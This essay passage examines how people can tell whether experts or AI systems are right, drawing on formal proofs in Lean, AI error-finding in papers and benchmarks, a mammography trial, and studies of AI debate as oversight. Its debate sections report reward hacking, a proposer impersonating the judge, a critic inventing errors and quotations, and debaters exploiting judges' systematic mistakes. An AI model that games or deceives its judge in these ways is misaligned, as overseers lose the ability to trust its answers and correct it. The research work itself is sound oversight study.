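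The usual reply is that such positions hardly ever occur. David Wu, who created KataGo, has said that looped groups are normally very rare. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* makes a similar point about fortresses. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games between versions of the program, and code to detect fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the complexity. The commenter thinks it would not be very difficult to build a slightly weaker Stockfish that handles fortresses correctly. The developers' choice makes sense for winning games, but someone who wants correct verdicts might prefer the weaker program.

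Serious engine errors are rare, which is also a good reason not to overrule an engine on instinct. Suppose an engine is badly wrong about one position in 1,000 and an expert always notices, but the expert also objects wrongly to nine of the other 999. Then only one objection in ten is right. An objection deserves more weight if the expert can back it up, for example by showing that a king can shuffle in and out of a corner forever.

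Loops are rare in ordinary games, but that is less reassuring when someone chooses the positions. The attacker produced loops consistently, and an AI system that gains from a favourable verdict could likewise learn to produce whatever its judge misreads. Experts also don't argue about a random sample of positions. Commentators return to a famous game because something unusual happened in it, so an engine may misjudge a larger share of those positions than of positions in ordinary play.

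## Finding errors in mathematics, science and medicine

A chess player who doubts an engine can play out the position. In other fields, people need other ways to check whether the machine or the expert is right, and some fields have much better ones than others. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line. A mistake in a scientific paper may become known only when its author admits it or someone repeats the work, and a radiologist may wait two years to learn that they missed a cancer.

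### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks them. This checking requires no mathematical insight and works the same way whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the knight move that refuted Alekhine's recommendation, though it can be millions of lines long.

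Writing a proof in Lean exposes gaps that readers pass over. If a paper cancels x from both sides of x·a = x·b to conclude that a = b, most referees will read on. Lean rejects the step until someone proves that x isn't zero, because if x is zero, the equation holds for any a and b.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to use on ordinary papers. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 person-years of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days.

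### The longest proof in mathematics

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of them, as infinite families plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

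The company Axiom Math published a formal version of the proof in October 2026. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems this work exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. The formal proof had to depart more significantly from the published record in 34 places, about one for every 440 pages.

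The most serious of these concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the 1986 proof depended on an assertion that has counterexamples. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), attributes the proof to Walter and identifies one counterexample as PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. The theorem itself is true. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove it another way, using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's 1976 work.

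Cureton, Ilin and colleagues point out in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal version otherwise follows the original proof. It therefore tests the experts' reasoning as well as their conclusion. The experts were right about the theorem but wrong about part of the proof, much as Goldberg was right that 23.a3 wins but gave faulty analysis to support it. Mathematicians who relied on the classification don't have to withdraw their results, but nobody could be sure of that until someone repaired the proof. An earlier repair had been slow. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but filling one of the gaps took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages.

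Formalizers have found mistakes elsewhere too. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes how a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize part of the same classification and found conflicting definitions in two classic texts, along with wrong signs and subscripts. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, formalized the main results of a single paper without any language model and uncovered many errors and omissions. This suggests that people find many of the errors because they have to write everything out, and that AI helps mainly by making that practical.

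### What a person still has to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. A person has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version that Anthropic proved requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

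A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which does little damage because nobody can prove it. If someone had stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would have accepted a fairly short proof, since Fermat proved that case. A careless reader might have taken it for a proof of the whole theorem.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification, and had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and no valid proof of it could exist. But a valid proof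 could still exist if the list had an extra entry, because adding to a complete list leaves it complete.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts about 372 open problems. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code stated the main theorem.

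OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as normal in advanced mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as we would expect if formal checking works. But this is weak evidence, because Buzzard attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error.

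A formal proof can also reach the same theorem by a different route from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. The formal proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the written argument is sound, which someone checking an expert's reasoning needs to know.

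A difference between a formal proof and the published version does not show that the expert made a mistake. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it draws on. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones, and others used different definitions, but none of the differences Asher investigated was an error in the papers.

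The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug. A separate checking program had also accepted the disproof, because the week-old version that people ran had a different bug. Both programs now have fixes, and getting a false proof past two independently written checkers is still much harder than getting it past one.

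### Checking thousands of papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI had translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside count of 27,939 papers. The AI recorded that it had refuted a key result in 1,109 of them, about 4 percent, according to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

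This does not mean that 4 percent of the papers are wrong, because the AI can misread a theorem and give a valid counterexample to something the paper never claimed. It may also miss an assumption that specialists take for granted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* includes a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. Some of the proofs also assume well-known theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean.

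Some of the records do point to real gaps. One paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, always reaches its minimum. The AI gave a counterexample, a function that approaches zero without reaching it, as 1/x does when x grows. The mistake affected several theorems. The AI added the missing condition and proved corrected versions, so a published correction may be enough.

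Authors can settle such cases quickly. Zeilberger (2026) confirmed that one of his papers in the collection had a faulty but easily fixed step in the proof of a lemma. The lemma was correct, and he suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma. DeepMind had not contacted authors before the release, so nobody knows how many of the 1,109 records are right. Asking authors about a random hundred records would give a reasonable estimate.

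That would take up a lot of experts' time, which is why some people object to AI-written mathematics. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue, as they did in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it. They think large numbers of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires. The classification counts against their view, because 40 years of reading and use had left the 1986 mistake in place. But the theorem that mathematicians had come to trust was true, and Axiom repaired its proof with two of the experts who understood it best.

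### Scientific papers

Most scientific papers make claims about the world, and no program can check such claims by logic alone. To test whether AI can find mistakes in these papers, researchers need examples whose mistakes are already known.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors. Each error had been acknowledged by its paper's authors or described in a retraction notice. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the test, found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported were among the 91. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

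The 6.1 percent figure probably understates how often o3 was right. A paper may contain mistakes that its author never acknowledged, and a model that finds one of these gets marked wrong. SPOT can also mark a model right when it points to the right theorem but gives an irrelevant reason.

Later in 2025, *To Err Is Human*, by Bianchi and colleagues, used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI research. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. That is far higher than o3's 6.1 percent on SPOT, partly because the two figures measure different things. SPOT gave credit only for errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, while the newer checker got credit for any objective mistake, including a small slip in a formula or table. It found an average of 5.9 such mistakes per paper at a leading 2025 conference.

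Even a good checker will raise mostly false alarms when serious errors are rare. Imagine that a journal checks 1,000 papers, of which 5 percent are seriously flawed. The checker flags 60 percent of the flawed papers and 10 percent of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed papers | 30 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 95 | 855 |

Only 30 of the 125 papers the checker flags, or 24 percent, are flawed. If 20 percent of the papers were flawed, the same checker would flag 120 flawed papers and 80 sound ones, so 60 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would help even more. With 5 percent of papers flawed, there would then be 30 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

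A checker whose flags are right only 24 percent of the time can still save experts a lot of work. If an expert needs four hours to check a paper, reading all 1,000 would take 4,000 hours and find at most 50 flawed papers, or one every 80 hours. Reading only the 125 flagged papers would take 500 hours and find up to 30, or one about every 17 hours. But if the journal published the flags without checking them, it would cast doubt on 95 sound papers to expose 30 flawed ones. The journal also couldn't treat the other 875 papers as verified, since 20 of them are flawed.

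### Wrong answers in the answer key

Experts also write the answer keys for the exams that developers use to test AI. When a strong model disagrees with the key, the key is sometimes wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI systems. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). It used human experts and its own literature-searching AI, and estimated that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers. One answer gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson and expect it to be a solid at room temperature.

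The exam's organisers then arranged their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18 percent. The gap between 29 and 18 percent shows that an audit's result depends on who judges the disputed answers. It doesn't show that either group was careless, because the two reviews used different questions and standards. *HLE-Verified* (2026) combined expert review with checks by AI models and still marked 689 of the 2,500 questions as uncertain.

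The way the organisers chose questions probably increased the share with wrong answers in the key. They rejected questions on which leading models gave the same answer as the expert. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 80 percent correctly. The models will disagree with the key on 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys. They will also disagree with it on nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, in most cases because they gave the right answer. About 50 of the roughly 240 questions that remain, or 21 percent, will have wrong keys, compared with 5 percent of those submitted.

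Older exams have the same problem, although fewer of their answers are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck a widely used multiple-choice exam. They estimated that 6.49 percent of its questions contain errors, but found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they analysed. The errors included badly written questions as well as wrong answers.

Errors in the key also make very high scores suspicious. If 15 of every 100 answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores 90 percent must have matched at least five of the wrong ones, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

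### Cancers that appear between screenings

In medicine, a later diagnosis can settle a question that experts disagree about. For example, a woman whose mammogram looked clear may notice a lump and be diagnosed with cancer before her next screening. Doctors call this an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were already visible on the earlier scan, and others grew later. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the opinion of whoever read that scan, so researchers can use interval cancers as ground truth to measure how many cancers screening missed.

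A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used this measure to compare two ways of reading mammograms. For half the women, two radiologists read each scan without AI. For the other half, software rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read the ones with the highest risk. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

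Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. They measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening with AI found 338 cancers, and 82 more appeared before the next screening, so sensitivity was 338/420, or 80.5 percent. Without AI, the figures were 262 and 93, so sensitivity was 262/355, or 73.8 percent. The AI group had no more false alarms than the group screened without AI.

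Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were almost the same size, so if all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Most of them would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer a few years early can save a life, but some tumours grow so slowly that treating them does only harm, and sensitivity counts finding either kind as a success.

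The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can screen at least as well with this software as without it, and in the interim results the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. The trial doesn't show how well the software would do alone, or who was right when a radiologist and the software disagreed about a particular scan. To find that out, researchers would have to follow up the disputed scans separately, including those where the radiologist overruled the software.

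### Comparing doctors and AI on diagnosis

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) compared AI with doctors on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. The correct answer was the published diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which ran on o3, was right about 80 percent of the time, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent.

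The gap is too large to dismiss, but the conditions favoured the AI. The physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. They were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The journal also chooses these cases because they are unusually difficult. Language models helped to run the study too. One made up plausible results for medical tests that the published case didn't mention, and another decided whether each diagnosis was close enough to the published one.

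None of the patients was healthy, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. A system that recognises rare diseases very well may also suspect them in people who have a cold. As with the 1,000 papers, its value in an ordinary clinic would depend heavily on how often it did that, because most patients there don't have a rare disease. A trial that follows ordinary patients to see what happens to them, like the Swedish one, could measure how often these false alarms occur.

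### Judgements that nothing settles soon

For some expert judgements, such as the choice between research proposals in TASTE, no later outcome shows which judgement was right. Policy advice is often just as hard to check. Imagine that a city's economists advise against capping rents, a machine judge recommends a cap, and the city adopts one. Five years later, builders have put up fewer homes than before. The economists blame the cap, while its supporters blame high interest rates. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap. Researchers can compare the city with similar ones, but they may disagree about which are similar enough.

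People can still check parts of the advice. Before the city decides, the economists and the machine can each predict how many homes builders will complete and how much rents will rise with the cap. If the machine predicts better over many such decisions, that is a good reason to trust its forecasts, but not much of a reason to accept its recommendation, which also depends on how to weigh people who already have a home in the city against people still looking for one.

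## Debate between machines before a weaker judge

When neither a formal proof nor a later outcome can settle a disagreement, a person may still learn something by having two machines argue about it. A wrong verdict may have a flaw that the person would never find alone but would recognise once someone pointed it out. AI researchers have used this idea to design a procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

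### The protocol on a chessboard

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. It has five steps:

1. Show both AI systems the same question.
2. Have each one state an answer.
3. Let them take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. Have the judge read the exchange and choose a winner.
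5. Reward the winner at the loser's expense, so that training strengthens whatever wins.

After training, a system can answer questions directly, without a debate each time. The hope is that it will give honest answers because those are the easiest to defend. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The 1960 game between Botvinnik and Tal shows how this could work. Suppose one AI system, the proposer, defends Goldberg's claim that White wins with 25.Bf3, and another, the critic, denies it. The critic answers with the engine's move, 25...Ra8, and plays on until it captures the attacked bishop. Even a weak player can then see that White has lost the extra piece and that the claim has failed.

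If the critic had considered only 25...b6, as the human analysts did, the false claim might well have survived. The judge learns the truth only if the critic is good enough to find the right reply.

Suppose a dispute takes ten moves to settle, five by each side, with about 30 legal moves each time. There are 30^10 possible sequences, about 6 × 10^14. A complete certificate, with one answer by White to every possible reply by Black, would still contain 30^5 lines, about 24 million. In a debate, the judge follows only one line of ten moves, in which the proposer plays White and the critic plays Black. If White is winning, the proposer has a good answer to every move the critic picks, and if not, the critic always has a reply that stops the win, so with perfect play on both sides this single line gives the same result as a full search.

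Irving and colleagues make the same point with Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by a superhuman program is good, but can count the score after two copies of the program have played the game out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss as a debate about who wins.

A debate in words works similarly. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement attacks the one before instead of listing everything in favour of a destination, and a system that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

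### What a judge with little time could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about how much a limited judge could settle through debate. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

By itself, H can answer only the questions in a class called P. If an AI system gives it a certificate to check, it can settle the questions in a larger class, NP. With a proposer and a critic who make one statement each, H can settle questions of the form

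there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

where q is the question, x is the proposer's statement and y is the critic's reply. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

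Counting primes shows how debate reduces the judge's work. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose the proposer claims there are 169. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the proposer must split that half again. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

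The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires both debaters to play perfectly, which could take them an exponential amount of computing, and the judge to apply H without error. Any facts the debaters reveal must also be genuine, since a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody can show the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

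They also list ways a human judge might fall short of H. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may lose track of a long exchange even if they could check each step. Some judgements depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, but a debate follows only one thread. A dishonest debater might also build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither the other debater nor the judge can feasibly locate.

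### Seeing more and thinking better

In 2018 AI systems couldn't yet argue well in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of an image. When those pixels were chosen at random from the lit part of the digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar both saw the whole image. Each named a digit, then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

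The liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. When any wrong answer by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater could not point to the dark gap that shows a digit isn't an 8.

The debaters in this experiment could see something the judge could not. Irving and colleagues chose this design because existing AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who could reason better. Later researchers did the same with text by giving debaters a long story, hiding it from the judge and asking the judge a question about it.

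Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023 and found that human judges did better with debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report that many of the judges' errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges answer questions about stories the judges could not read. In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate's advantage over consultancy was much smaller on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full.

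When the judge can't see a text, debate helps because the debaters can quote from it. Suppose the question is whether a character burned a letter. If he did, one debater can quote the sentence in which he burns it, and the other has no such sentence to quote. The judge only has to read the quotation. A chess player who doubts an engine, however, can already see the whole board but not what will happen in 20 moves' time, which no quotation can show. Results with hidden texts therefore show mainly that debate helps people find evidence. They are a weaker guide to whether it helps people follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

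Consultancy is also easy to beat. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent. In practice, a person who consults an AI system would normally get the system's own best answer.

### An experiment with 507 human judgements

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a large test without hidden texts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as early supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were members of the public without expertise in the topics.

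Each person chose a statement, read one exchange and chose again. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the people in each started with the right general belief about the topic and the rest with the wrong one. The 507 judgements cover five conditions, including consultancy and two kinds of group discussion.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
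| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The voting figures come from a reanalysis of judgements in the debate and discussion conditions, with each group's decision counted as one answer. Discussion itself did not help. In one condition, people's scores rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after they read a debate, and were 62.2 percent after they discussed it with each other.

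The final accuracy is low, given that a judge choosing between two statements would be right half the time by guessing. The published percentages match 53 right answers from 92 people in the debate condition, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least that many right about 9 times in 100. Even with weighted voting, the group was wrong about a third of the time.

Much of the debate group's improvement also came from its unusually poor start of 41.3 percent. If that was partly bad luck, guessing again would have moved the group back towards 50. The consultancy group started at 51.3 percent, so it had less to gain in this way. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate changes minds in the right direction more often than the wrong one, but weak evidence that it beats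 consultancy by much.

Confidence was more informative. Across the debate and discussion conditions, 61.3 percent of judgements after the debate were right. Of those made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100, 74.0 percent were right. A supervisor could therefore accept only the confident judgements and send the rest for further work. Raising the confidence threshold to 85 brought accuracy to 75.0 percent but left only 27.6 percent of the judgements.

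Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges of the same debates:

| Model judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The training data probably included many of the facts, so a debate gave most of the models little new information, and half of what they read argued capably for the wrong answer. People would have done much better by asking GPT-4o for its answer than by judging a debate. But they would have been deferring to the model, which would not work on a question that no model could already answer.

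### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the proposal. Neither had to defend a position it judged false. A weaker model then decided whether the proposed solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict by running the code or comparing the answer with the known solution.

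They did not use plain accuracy to score the judges, because a judge that approves everything looks accurate whenever most solutions are right. They used a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The researchers averaged two F1 scores, one for spotting right solutions and one for spotting wrong ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all 100 is 70 percent accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its average is only 0.41.

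Compared with a proposer arguing alone, adding a critic raised this average by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. For example, the critic might offer an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge both read the critic's objections and checked them, instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was present. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the study covered only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako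 and Goyal, 2026), an update that added mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

A strong chess engine easily meets the first condition when the judge is human. Whether the second is met depends on the judge. A judge who reads "25...Ra8 wins the bishop" and sets up the board to test it is checking the claim, but one who concludes that the move must be bad because the engine disagrees is only trusting a different machine.

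Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's first objection provided nearly all the benefit. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique would be a more efficient way to check a verdict.

### Training debaters without training them to cheat

These experiments used debate to judge answers from finished models, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed it for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker Google model as judge. The judge voted on each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

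They first trained the proposer without a critic. Its rewards rose, but its answers eventually got worse because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. The proposer began adding remarks that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training it was impersonating another participant in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's assessments also became shorter and more superficial.

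This did not happen with a critic. The share of right answers peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between judging by a weak model and judging by the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, since someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

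However, the critic was not honest. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. They think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge without such restrictions, but they accept that a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it received no reward for agreeing.

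When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and errors, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply partly made up for the weaker judge. A reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found.

Another of their tests is less encouraging for the idea that truth has an advantage. They trained a critic with the answer key, rewarding it when the judge reached the right verdict. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly, so an honest debater that knows the answer can still lose if the judge doesn't follow its reasons.

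### Exploiting a judge's mistakes

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate during debate training, while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Training can therefore improve the answers while making the debates worse. That may be acceptable to someone who wants only the answers, but someone reading a debate to decide whether an expert was wrong could be misled by the spurious objections.

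Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a debater can aim for them. In the ten-move dispute, a complete certificate had about 24 million lines. If the judge misreads the final position in one line out of 1,000, about 24,000 lines end in a wrong verdict. If nobody can predict which lines these are, a debate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in one. But if the judge always overrates an exposed king, for example, a debater that has noticed this will steer towards exposed kings. Its opponent may be unable to avoid them without conceding something else. The successful lies about handwritten digits exploited predictable errors in this way, and so did the loops that beat KataGo.

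One response is to design debates that can withstand some mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a human judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting the critic change some of the human answers that the debate relies on. A claim that survives these changes is less likely to depend on a few human mistakes.

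Another response is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury is harder to exploit than a single judge. The results with model judges give this some support. When panels discussed their verdicts after a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven copies of one model, but rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels that mixed different models. In three-judge panels of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the different models.

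### Advisers who look for agreement

Some researchers think competition is the wrong approach. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the crux of their disagreement. After each exchange, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the final verdict.

They used 620 expert-level exam questions on which the two advisers disagreed and one of them was right. Averaged over the tests, the results were:

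| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't respond to each other | 57.0% |
| Looking for agreement | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger adviser's answer | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was right each time, so a judge guessing at random would score 50 percent. Debate did no better than that here with a very weak judge, and hearing two separate explanations helped the judge more than hearing a debate.

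But the judge contributed almost nothing to the best method. The two advisers reached agreement on at least 96 percent of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers it saw, including nearly all the wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that an adviser who wasn't could mislead the judge. Their method may be a good way to get an answer from two cooperative experts, but it does little to check them.

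Even a debate that ends in the right verdict can mislead the judge about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually choose among many true arguments that would win. In the chess debate, the critic could refute 25.Bf3 and stop there. It could also pick true remarks that make the analyst, Goldberg, look careless and leave out that he was right about 23.a3, so that the judge reaches the correct verdict on the move but forms an unfair opinion of him.

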